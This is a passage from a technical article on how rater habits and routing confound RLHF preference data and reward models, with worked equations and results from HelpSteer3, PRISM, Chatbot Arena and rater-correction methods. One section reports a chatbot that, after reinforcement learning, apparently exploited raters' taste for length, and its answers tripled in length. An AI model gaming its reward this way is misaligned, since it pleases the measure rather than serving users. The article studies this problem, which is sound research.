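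The random division still matters because if the researchers gave the hard cases to experts and the easy ones to novices, they couldn't tell how much the tool would help a novice with a hard case.

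## How the confounding enters preference data and reward models

In a split-plot study, a radiologist's severity cancels because the same person gives both scores. A rater's severity likewise cancels when they compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't distort a preference pair by itself. But raters also differ in how consistently they pick the better answer, in their taste for features such as length, formatting or caution, and in whether they tend to favor the first or second answer. These differences don't cancel, and routing can tie each of them to a type of prompt.

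### Severity in a preference pair

Suppose that rater r values an answer y at

v(r, y) = q(y) + u(r) × L(y) − s(r).

Quality q and severity s are the same as in the additive model. L(y) is the answer's length, and u(r) is how much the rater likes length. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, bases a choice on the difference between two values. If we add two terms for the rater's habits, the probability that r picks y₁ over y₂ is

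P = σ(β(r) × [v(r, y₁) − v(r, y₂)] + h(r))
= σ(β(r) × [q(y₁) − q(y₂) + u(r) × (L(y₁) − L(y₂))] + h(r)).

The rater's severity s(r) cancels because it lowers both answers' scores by the same amount. The comparison still depends on the rater's consistency β(r), taste u(r) and position habit h(r), which is positive for a rater who favors the first answer.

A standard reward model has none of these terms. If we write the reward as R(x, y), to keep r for the rater, training minimizes

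loss = −Σ log σ(R(x, chosen answer) − R(x, rejected answer)).

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. With many labels on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the log-odds of the labels. If 73% of the labels favor one answer, that gap is 1. The reward model therefore learns everything inside σ, including the habits of whoever labeled that kind of pair.

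Anything that raises or lowers the rewards of both answers to a prompt by the same amount also cancels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't learn from preference pairs whether a medical answer with a reward of 3 is better than a cooking answer with a reward of 2.

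Votes on Chatbot Arena provide good evidence that severity can change without changing preferences. On this public website, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13.

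The rise in "both are bad" votes remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, so harder prompts alone don't seem to explain it. The same voters also became more likely to vote this way over time, by 1.90 points a month over the whole period, although the researchers could identify voters only by network address, which several people may share.

Rater severity can affect preference data again when a team deletes pairs based on raters' labels. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference could mark "neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues removed any sample with even one such label. If three raters label each hard prompt and each independently uses this option 5% of the time, the team loses 14% of the hard prompts. If stricter raters use it 15% of the time, the team loses 39%. The reward model then trains on fewer comparisons between two poor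 answers, on the prompts where poor answers are most common.

### Consistency

Suppose a rater with a consistency of 2 compares two answers whose quality differs by 0.5. The log-odds of picking the better one are 2 × 0.5 = 1, or a 73% chance. A rater with a consistency of 1 has the same chance when the answers differ by 1.0. In both cases, 73% of the labels agree with the true ranking, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.

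If both raters compared the second pair of answers, the more consistent one would pick the better answer 88% of the time and the other 73%, so enough shared pairs would reveal the difference in consistency. If the first rater gets only legal prompts and the second only cooking prompts, we can double one rater's consistency and halve the quality gap in every pair that rater compared without changing the probability of any choice, as with ability and easiness in GLAD.

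This affects how much the chatbot improves in each subject. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(reward gap / κ), where κ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose κ is 1 and good and bad answers differ in quality by 1.0 in both subjects. Training multiplies the odds of the good answer by 7.4 where the raters' consistency was 2, and by 2.7 where it was 1.

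Individual raters can be inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between crowd workers and chatbots, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which a person rated the same model's answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search kept only differences of at least 15 points, so these cases show that large inconsistencies occur but not how often.

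In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) were early to study raters whose consistency depends on the question. They noted that reward learning treated all feedback as if it came from one person, and they replaced the constant β with a function of the two things being compared. Four simulated raters compared clips of a cart balancing a pole or of a two-legged figure walking. Each rater was most consistent in one region of possible clips and less consistent farther away. The researchers sent each comparison either to a random rater or to the one who was most consistent on it.

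| Final reward, mean and standard deviation of five runs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most consistent rater | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is clear. In balancing, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so five runs aren't enough to be sure. Some comparisons had no suitable rater because they involved clips from two different specialties. Choosing more similar clips raised the walking result to 950 but lowered the balancing result to 580.

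This experiment favors routing because all four raters wanted the same behavior and differed only in how reliably they recognized it. If their tastes had also differed, routing would have tied each taste to one region. The algorithm also required each rater's true consistency as an input. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this value can't be known for real people and leave estimating it to later work.

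### Taste and position

For example, a short answer might have a quality of 1.0 and a long answer a quality of 0.5, with a length difference of one unit. If the taste for length is 1 among specialists and 0 among crowd workers, and everyone has a consistency of 1, specialists prefer the long answer with log-odds of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, or 62% of the time. Crowd workers prefer it with log-odds of −0.5, or 38% of the time.

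If specialists label all the medical prompts and crowd workers all the cooking prompts, the reward model learns that the long answer is better by 0.5 in medicine and worse by 0.5 in cooking. It can learn both because the prompt is one of its inputs. The reward for medicine then reflects the specialists' taste and, as with the lesion outlines, testing on held-out pairs won't expose the problem if the same specialists labeled them. If each group had labeled half the prompts in each subject, the votes would have split evenly, and the model would have learned no difference between the two answers in either subject.

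Medical answers may need to be longer. If w is the true value of extra length in medicine, the labels determine only the sum w + u(specialists). The same applies to caution. If the raters of medical prompts favor answers that end by recommending a doctor, we can't tell from their labels alone whether patients need that advice or the raters just like it.

Some tastes concern only particular content. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found examples in ratings of harmful language. In one dataset, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, with about nine ratings per comment. Age had no clear effect by itself, but hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The researchers could find this interaction because people of different ages had rated the same comments. These were ratings of single comments, but a taste like this wouldn't cancel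 in a preference pair if only one answer contained hateful words.

A rater's tendency to favor one position does less harm if the order of the answers is random. Suppose the true log-odds of preferring the better answer are 1, and a rater adds 0.5 for whichever answer comes first. The rater picks the better answer 82% of the time when it is first and 62% when it is second. The average is 72%, barely below the 73% expected without the habit. If one model's answers always come first, however, the habit inflates that model's apparent quality, and the reward model may learn to reward its style.

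*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. It suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters remembered the later answer better. Separate helpfulness scores also favored the second answer, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which fits the first explanation. But raters saw both answers while scoring, so position bias could have affected those scores too.

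### HelpSteer3-Preference: two vendors and four subsets

HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor to that dataset, has 40,476 samples labeled by more than 6,400 people. Scale AI supplied the raters for the general, STEM and code subsets, and Translated supplied them for the multilingual subset. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

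Preferences cluster around −2 and 2 in each of Scale AI's subsets, but around 0 in the labels from the other vendor, Translated. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations from before April 2023, when people may have asked weaker chatbots simpler questions.

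Where the other prompts came from suggests that neither explanation is enough by itself:

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Preferences cluster around |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 |
| STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and 2 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 |

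Both shapes appeared in ratings from Scale AI's raters and in ratings of answers to ShareGPT prompts, so something else must have mattered, such as the language, the models that wrote the answers, or changes in the instructions between the two projects. Each vendor rated its own subsets, so we can't use shared pairs to measure how much of the difference came from the raters.

The strength of a preference matters because the team used it in training. Their version of the loss is

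loss = −Σ m × log σ(R(x, chosen answer) − R(x, rejected answer)),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If one vendor's raters say "better" where another's would say "slightly better", each of their pairs counts twice as much. Developers have a reason to use this version anyway. In tests on the earlier dataset, it raised a reward model's score on RewardBench from 91.5 to 92.7.

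Reward models trained on different vendors' data also differed in the kinds of answers they scored highly. Wang and colleagues trained one model, which they call the English model, on Scale AI's three subsets and another on the multilingual subset. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their length and formatting.

| Share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer | English model | Multilingual model |
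|---|---|---|
| Both answers short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Correct answer short, incorrect answer long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Correct answer short, incorrect answer long and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |

With style held equal, the two models are equally good. When the incorrect answer is longer, the English model's accuracy falls by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. Both models judged the same test pairs, so the difference must come from how they were trained, and most likely from their data. But the training data differ in vendor, language and prompts all at once.

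The instructions differed too. The team asked code raters to check whether programs had enough comments, which tend to make answers longer. The next table compares the subsets, and its last column gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on each subset alone and tested on pairs where the incorrect answer has the advantage in style.

| Subset | Vendor | How much longer preferred answers were | Accuracy |
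|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 8.7% | 67.5% |
| STEM | Scale AI | 10.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | Scale AI | 19.4% | 52.2% |
| Multilingual | Translated | 3.6% | 80.0% |

The code model does little better than chance on these pairs, while the STEM model, which was also trained on labels from Scale AI's raters, does much better. A habit shared across the vendor's raters therefore can't explain the gap. The instructions for code may explain part of it, but good programs may also need more text than good answers to other questions.

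Raters also gave short reasons for their choices, but these don't clearly show how much they cared about length. Words related to length appear in 38.0% of the reasons for code and 21.7% of the multilingual ones. The code reasons were also longer, averaging 247 characters compared with 144, and a longer explanation has more room to mention any topic.

Reinforcement learning made the taste for length much stronger. The team used each reward model to train the same chatbot, then measured its answers on three benchmarks:

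| Average answer length in characters | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,828 | 3,020 | 3,790 |
| Trained with the English reward model | 6,920 | 10,203 | 13,133 |
| Trained with the multilingual reward model | 1,830 | 2,946 | 3,607 |

In the English subsets, preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones, even though the guidelines told raters to lean toward the shorter answer when two seemed tied. After training, the chatbot's answers were more than three times as long as before. Wang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot exploited the raters' preference for longer answers. They suggest that many of the general raters, who needed no particular expertise, liked explanations suited to beginners.

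The two training runs also used different prompts, learning rates and numbers of steps, so the reward model may not explain the whole difference. The longer answers scored well on Arena Hard. The English reward model raised the chatbot's score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. But a language model grades that benchmark, and it may also give longer answers higher scores.

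A reward model trained on all four subsets scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, below both the English model (79.9%) and the multilingual one (82.4%). It also came last of the three on JudgeBench, a test of factual, logical, mathematical and coding judgments. The team attributes this to style having different effects in the English and multilingual data.

### How filtering raises agreement

High agreement between raters is weaker evidence that their habits don't matter much if the labels that disagree most were removed first. Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Before calculating it, they kept only the three labels closest to each other for each pair of answers, and deleted the pair if even those differed by more than two points.

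For HelpSteer2-Preference, which used almost the same procedure, the researchers reported agreement at each step:

| Labels included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| The three closest labels, without the 10% of tasks where they still differed too much | 0.843 |
| Also without the 22% of tasks whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

The raters were no better in the last row than in the first. Suppose five raters choose between two answers by tossing coins. At least three coins will always match, so keeping the three closest labels gives perfect agreement on random labels. The effect is in the same direction but weaker on a six-level preference scale, or when only three people labeled the pair.

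Other datasets also filter heavily. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an agreement of 0.701, with 15% of samples removed because raters couldn't reach a consensus. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks, and that the project excluded about half of all annotations.

Filtering may be a good way to remove careless labels, but it also removes evidence about raters. Suppose five people compare a long answer with a short one and give 2, 2, 2, −1 and −2, where positive numbers favor the long answer. The filter keeps the three 2s, so the remaining data show complete agreement and no sign that two raters preferred the short answer. A rater who often disagrees with the others will lose most of their labels, and only those on which they agreed will remain, so an estimate of that rater's preferences will be too close to the average.

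Filtering labels by rater agreement doesn't remove a preference that everyone on a route shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this argument to working conditions. If stressful work pushes many raters' preferences in the same direction, collecting more labels from them won't average out the effect, and agreement checks won't remove it. They propose this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it on public models, and have not yet shown that it happens. They also note that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs and often lack detailed routing logs.

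Each sample in HelpSteer3-Preference has a domain, a language, an overall preference, and up to three individual scores with reasons, according to NVIDIA's release page, *HelpSteer 3*. The example records contain no rater IDs. We can infer the vendor from the domain, but we can't tell which scores came from the same person, so we can't estimate any annotator's consistency or taste from these records.

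### Raters who write their own prompts

In some datasets, raters judge only answers to prompts they wrote themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people to talk with chatbots about topics of their choice and score the answers. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the rater, a much better record than in most preference data. But if people who ask about religion prefer cautious answers, we still can't tell whether religious questions call for caution or the people who ask them like it.

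According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM instructed its models to keep answers under 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. This kept annotators' taste in length from having much effect. PRISM also introduced another kind of routing, in which the model that scored highest on the first answers wrote all the later ones in the conversation. A model may have scored highest partly because the person happened to score it generously, in which case its later scores will tend to be lower even if its answers are equally good. The dataset keeps the first scores, so an analyst can take this into account.

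Chatbot Arena has the same connection between prompts and raters, but the website chooses which two models answer. A lawyer can't reserve her questions for a favorite model, so comparisons between two models are fairly well protected from differences in who votes on each. Results for a particular subject are harder to interpret. If a model wins most votes on legal prompts, people who bring legal questions to the site prefer it, but lawyers and their clients may ask different legal questions and want different answers.

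Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar case in which medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed, technical answers. They treat the prompt and answers like the treatment in a medical trial, and the preference like the outcome. Predicting how one group would judge another group's prompts normally requires two conditions. No unrecorded factor may influence both the prompts people write and the answers they prefer, and each group must have some chance of judging every relevant kind of prompt and answer. Both conditions can fail when people judge only their own prompts.

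### Tying the rater's objective to the prompt

To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset with two parts. In one, raters chose the more helpful answer, mostly to ordinary requests. In the other, they chose the more harmless answer, mostly to prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. The prompt therefore nearly identifies the rater's objective. Other researchers had added artificial harmlessness labels to the helpful part and helpfulness labels to the harmless part, so both kinds of prompt had both kinds of label.

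This let the team control the confounding. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, split equally between the objectives, and varied ρ, the share of pairs in which the objective matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, helpfulness raters judge only ordinary requests and harmlessness raters judge only provocative ones. At ρ = 0.5, the type of prompt is unrelated to the objective.

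They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the rater's objective but not the type of prompt:

- The base model takes the objective as one more input, alongside a numerical summary of the prompt and answer from a language model.
- The multihead model first converts the prompt and answer into 512 numbers without using the objective. It then passes them to one of two separate output networks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
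- The adversarial model adds a third network, which tries to guess the objective from the 512 numbers. Training penalizes the shared part of the model when the guess succeeds, so it learns to discard signs of the prompt's type and keep what helps predict preferences.

The table shows their accuracy on new pairs. In mismatched pairs, a rater with one objective judges the other kind of prompt.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Adversarial, matched |
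|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

As the objective became more closely tied to the prompt, all three models got worse at mismatched pairs, and at ρ = 1 their accuracy was only a few points above chance. Over the same range, accuracy on matched pairs rose. A developer who tested the models only on pairs routed like the training data would have concluded that the most confounded dataset was among the best.

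The adversarial design helped most at ρ = 0.8, where it beat the base model by 4.6 points on mismatched pairs. With no mismatched pairs in training, it was 1.4 points worse than the base model. Making 10% of the training pairs (3,000) mismatched raised the adversarial design's accuracy on such pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%, but raised the base model's by only one point. In this experiment, the adversarial design needed some overlap between raters and prompt types to improve on the base model.

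A second experiment shows that features of the answers can be confounded even when every label follows the same rule. The team calculated preferences from two existing scores for each answer, with a weight of 25% on truthfulness and 75% on following instructions. The reward models received the text but not the scores. When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, a model was right on 64.5% of new pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, it was right on 57.8%. A preference for length is similarly hard to separate from a preference for completeness, because complete answers are usually longer.

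The first experiment was easier than most real cases in one respect, because the models had access to each rater's objective, which real datasets rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring the objective from raters' written reasons, backgrounds or earlier choices, but they didn't test this.

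## Correcting reward-model training data

A developer who suspects that raters' habits have entered the training data can try to estimate those habits and take them out. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested one at a time:

1. Keep the rater, the route, the order of the answers and the date with every label, including labels that a quality filter would remove.
2. Check whether shared items connect the raters, both overall and within each type of prompt.
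3. Estimate the rater terms: severity for scores, and consistency, taste and position habit for preference pairs.
4. Test whether these terms change with the type of prompt.
5. Train the reward model on adjusted scores, or fit it together with the rater terms.
6. Drop the rater terms when the reward model scores new answers.

If the check in step 2 fails, the team needs a linking set or some random assignment first.

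### Adjusting scores before training

When raters give scores, the simplest correction adds each rater's estimated severity to that rater's scores and then trains the reward model as usual. This matters most if the team builds preference pairs from different raters' scores. Suppose a lenient rater (severity −0.5) scores an answer of quality 5.0, and a harsh rater (severity 0.5) scores an answer of quality 5.4 to the same prompt. Leaving noise aside, the scores are 5.5 and 4.9, so the pair would train the reward model to prefer the worse answer. Adding the severities gives 5.0 and 5.4, which restores the correct order.

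A choice between two answers has no score to adjust, so the team has to put the rater terms into the training itself.

### Fitting raters and rewards together

For scores, a joint loss can be

loss = Σ [y(i, r) − (R(i) − s(r))]² + λ Σ s(r)².

R(i) is the reward for item i. Training adjusts the reward model and the severities together. The second sum, which runs over the raters, is a shrinkage penalty that pulls each severity toward zero unless the rater's scores provide enough evidence of a difference. A suitable λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of severity across raters.

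*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated these quantities for the PRISM conversations, where people scored answers from 0 to 100. The standard deviation was 23.5 points for the noise and about 10.8 for the raters' general levels, so the penalty λ, which is the ratio of the two variances, would be about 4.8. This penalty has the same effect as giving every rater 4.8 extra ratings that show no severity. A rater with five real ratings keeps 51% of the estimated severity, and one with 20 keeps 81%.

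For preference pairs, let z be 1 if the rater chose the first answer and −1 if the rater chose the second. With the rater terms from the last section, the loss is

loss = −Σ log σ(z × (β(r) × [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) + u(r) × (L(y₁) − L(y₂))] + h(r)))
+ λ₁ Σ (log β(r))² + λ₂ Σ u(r)² + λ₃ Σ h(r)².

The penalties pull the estimates for each rater toward a consistency of 1, no individual preference for length and no position bias. After training, the developer keeps only R. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits a related model by alternately estimating the reward and the raters' consistency, which can vary with the context. The paper tests this method on simulations and language-model data.

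A joint fit of the reward model and rater severity can connect raters who share no items. If specialists and crowd workers label different medical questions with similar content, the reward model predicts similar scores, so the fit attributes a steady difference between the groups to severity. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studies the same structure in search engines, where one network predicts how relevant a result is and another predicts whether users look at its position on the page. Relevance and the effect of position are separable if results sometimes swap positions, or if the features of results in different positions overlap.

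This kind of link depends on the reward model being right. If the model can't recognize a subtle gap in a proof, a specialist who marks such proofs down will look harsh, and the joint fit will raise low scores that the proofs deserved. *Unidentified and Confounded?* likewise finds that the system that placed the results can distort the estimates when the model is misspecified, and proposes weights to reduce the distortion. Estimating severity from shared items first avoids this particular error.

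### What shrinkage assumes

Shrinkage treats all raters as draws from one population, so it assumes that specialists and crowd workers have the same average taste. If only specialists label a domain, a bias they share can end up in the reward model. Suppose three specialists label all the medical prompts, with tastes for length of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and longer medical answers are no better. Only the rater terms carry a penalty, so the loss is lowest when R adds 1.0 per unit of length in medical answers and the specialists' tastes are estimated as −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Dropping the rater terms removes the differences among the specialists but leaves their shared taste for length in R.

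Penalizing R as well makes the split depend on the number of specialists, which has nothing to do with medicine. If R's reward for length in medicine carries the same penalty as each specialist's taste, then with three specialists, a quarter of the shared taste is attributed to them and three quarters to R. With 99 specialists, only a hundredth is attributed to them. A separate average for each tier helps, again, only if both tiers labeled some of the same prompts.

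Even a small habit shared by annotators can matter. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, working conditions raise annotators' chance of preferring one kind of answer from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly adds 0.12 to the reward gap in favor of that kind of answer, and training a chatbot with that reward model could make the effect more visible.

### Rater terms on PRISM

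Raj's experiment comes closest to this procedure on real preference data, but it works in the opposite order. Raj first trained a reward model on pooled preference pairs, so the reward already included any habits that raters shared. Raj then fitted a line for each of 1,394 people to convert the reward into that person's scores, and shrank each line's slope and intercept toward the population values.

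| Method for predicting a person's held-out scores | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single line for all raters. Shrinking only the intercept, which measures how generous a rater is, reduced it by 7.5%. Shrinkage needed at least five ratings per rater to help, compared with 20 for separate lines without shrinkage. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters.

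Using a separate line for each annotator improved the predicted scores but not the choices between answers. Accuracy on preference pairs was 68.34% with or without the lines, because a line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher.

The intercepts may also reflect more than rater generosity. People in PRISM rated answers to their own prompts, so if the reward model overrates answers about religion, people who ask about religion will look harsh. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell from 8.6% to 5.9%, which suggests that some of it came from differences between conversations. This is less of a concern in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, where the gain was 9.7%. Its 100 raters gave 15,000 ratings to 150 prompts, the number expected if every rater rated every prompt.

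Raj also relabeled PRISM's pairs with the corrected rewards and trained chatbots on them. Accuracy on pairs from new people rose by 8.8 percentage points in a single run with one model and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with another. The gain is encouraging because these people had no rater terms of their own. But they too wrote their own prompts, so the test can't show whether the confounding decreased.

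### CrowdBT and am-ELO

Two earlier methods add rater terms to the Bradley-Terry model without training a reward model. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced CrowdBT, which gives rater r a probability η(r) of reporting the true preference and otherwise has the rater report the opposite:

P(i over j) = η(r) × σ(q(i) − q(j)) + (1 − η(r)) × σ(q(j) − q(i)).

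Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, instead multiply the quality gap by the rater's ability θ(r):

P(i over j) = σ(θ(r) × (q(i) − q(j))).

The next table compares two raters who are equally good at a gap of 1.

| Quality gap | CrowdBT, η = 0.8 | am-ELO, θ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

CrowdBT suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button no matter how obvious the choice is, while the am-ELO formula suits raters who make mistakes only when the options are close in quality.

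In the test of CrowdBT, 624 crowd workers made 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents, each time choosing which of two texts was harder to read. CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The pairs were random, so this small gain came without routing.

CrowdBT needs some outside information when many raters are unreliable. In a simulation where raters were right only a third of the time on average, it put 11% of pairs in the right order. Checking each rater on five pairs with known answers before fitting raised that share to 90%.

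CrowdBT also adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. This guarantees a solution even for a disconnected design, but it does so by pulling the estimated qualities of all the items together. If specialists and crowd workers compare separate sets of items, CrowdBT will estimate about the same average quality for both sets.

Liu and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena to rank 20 chatbots. They kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. Adding rater terms raised the chance of ranking a random win above a random loss from 75.0% to 75.8%. When they randomized or reversed some voters' choices, nearly all of those voters received negative ability estimates.

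In am-ELO, larger abilities can offset smaller quality gaps without changing any prediction, as larger consistencies could in the last section. Reversing the signs of both abilities and quality gaps also leaves every prediction unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore make the abilities sum to 1, which assumes that most voters are responsible. Without this constraint, two of five random starts produced rankings in one direction and three produced rankings in the opposite direction.

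Neither method has a term for rater taste, so neither would remove the specialists' preference for long answers. Estimates of rater consistency can also fail under routing. If a rater prefers one answer in a pair 70% of the time, CrowdBT can fit this rate with a perfect rater (η = 1) and a quality gap of 0.85, or with η = 0.8 and a gap of 1.61.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses CrowdBT's formula with a separate reliability for each comparison instead of each rater. This gives the model as many reliability terms as labels, so it works only if most comparisons are reliable. Labels that express a taste shared across a whole route agree with one another, so the method would be unlikely to assign them low reliability.

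### Testing whether raters change with the prompt

Assigning each rater a single consistency value may be too simple. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that raters' backgrounds and traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were in PRISM and PluriHarms. Inconsistency seemed to come from particular combinations of rater and topic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly notes that one fixed number can't describe a rater whose reliability depends on the context.

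*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates three ways to test whether raters' severity depends on the type of comment, using 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 people rated for hatefulness. An analyst can fit a separate Rasch model to each type of comment and compare each rater's severity across types, add a term for every combination of rater and type, or add a term for every combination of rater group and type.

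The team kept the separate fits on a common scale by fixing the difficulties of the survey questions. The average severity in each fit is still undetermined, because a constant can move between raters and comments, but that constant cancels when we compare two groups of raters. The typical Black rater's odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people. For the typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

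Most of the terms for individual raters were not significant, which is unsurprising because each rater had labeled only a few of the relevant comments.

### Fifteen raters and 19 summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's research on summarization. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. OpenAI collected these ratings to compare finished systems and did not train its reward model on them.

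T5 had the highest average score among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, the model trained with human feedback and a smaller one also trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human writers.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters made some summarizers look better than they were. That is hard to reconcile with the study's design, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. A harsh rater therefore lowered every summarizer's scores, and that severity, if constant, should have had little effect on the ranking.

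The corrected scores may not share a scale, because the researchers fitted a separate model for each summarizer and describe no anchor linking the 19 fits. Suppose two summarizers both have a quality of 2 logits. Raters with severities of 0 and 1 score the first, and raters with severities of 0 and −1 score the second. If each fit sets its own raters' average severity to zero, the correction gives the first summarizer a quality of 1.5 and the second 2.5, even though they are equally good.

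With nearly the same raters for every summarizer, this error would be small, but so would the effect of severity on the raw averages. The ranking may instead have changed because some raters were harsher on certain summarizers, which would be an interaction between rater and summarizer. The estimates may also be noisy, since each fit had only about 22 ratings per rater and estimated separate thresholds for every rater, even though most raters seldom used the low scores. Without a common anchor across the separate fits, a change in a rater's severity can't be distinguished from a shift of the scale.

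The researchers tried a joint model with a term for the summarizer but could not estimate it because of identification problems. These arose possibly because each summary belongs to only one summarizer, so adding a constant to the summarizer's term and subtracting it from the quality of all its summaries leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

If this was the problem, leaving out the summarizer term would solve it. A single model could then estimate one severity per rater from all the ratings, which would put the average quality of each summarizer's summaries on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and the new ranking needs this kind of check before anyone relies on it.

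### Five raters who judged the same conversations

*Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses safety ratings from five raters and 100 chatbot conversations, randomly selected from the DICES dataset. Every rater had answered six questions about every conversation, such as whether it contained bias or misinformation, with "no", "unsure" or "yes". Because the raters all judged the same conversations, differences between their ratings don't come from differences in the items they were given.

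The five raters' Rasch severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, with higher values for raters who reported harm less often. On a yes-or-no question that a rater of zero severity would answer yes half the time, the most lenient rater would say yes 70% of the time and the most severe 16%. Each rater was reasonably consistent, with an infit between 0.89 and 1.16. Assignment can't explain these differences, because all five rated the same conversations.

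A single severity may still correct these ratings poorly, because the six questions seem to measure more than one property. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.62 for political affiliation and 0.03 for violations of policy guidelines. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether correcting for severity would improve a reward model.

### Deleting labels to test a correction

Researchers could use crossed ratings like these to test whether correction works. They can delete the labels a router would not have collected, correct the rest, and compare the result with the full data.

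In the two-rater example, if A and B had both scored everything, the easy items would average 5.75 and the hard ones 4.25, a gap of 1.5. Using only A's scores for the easy items and B's for the hard ones gives a gap of 2.0. A successful correction would reduce the gap to 1.5.

With real ratings, the test would work as follows:

1. Divide the raters into two tiers, and train a difficulty predictor on other items.
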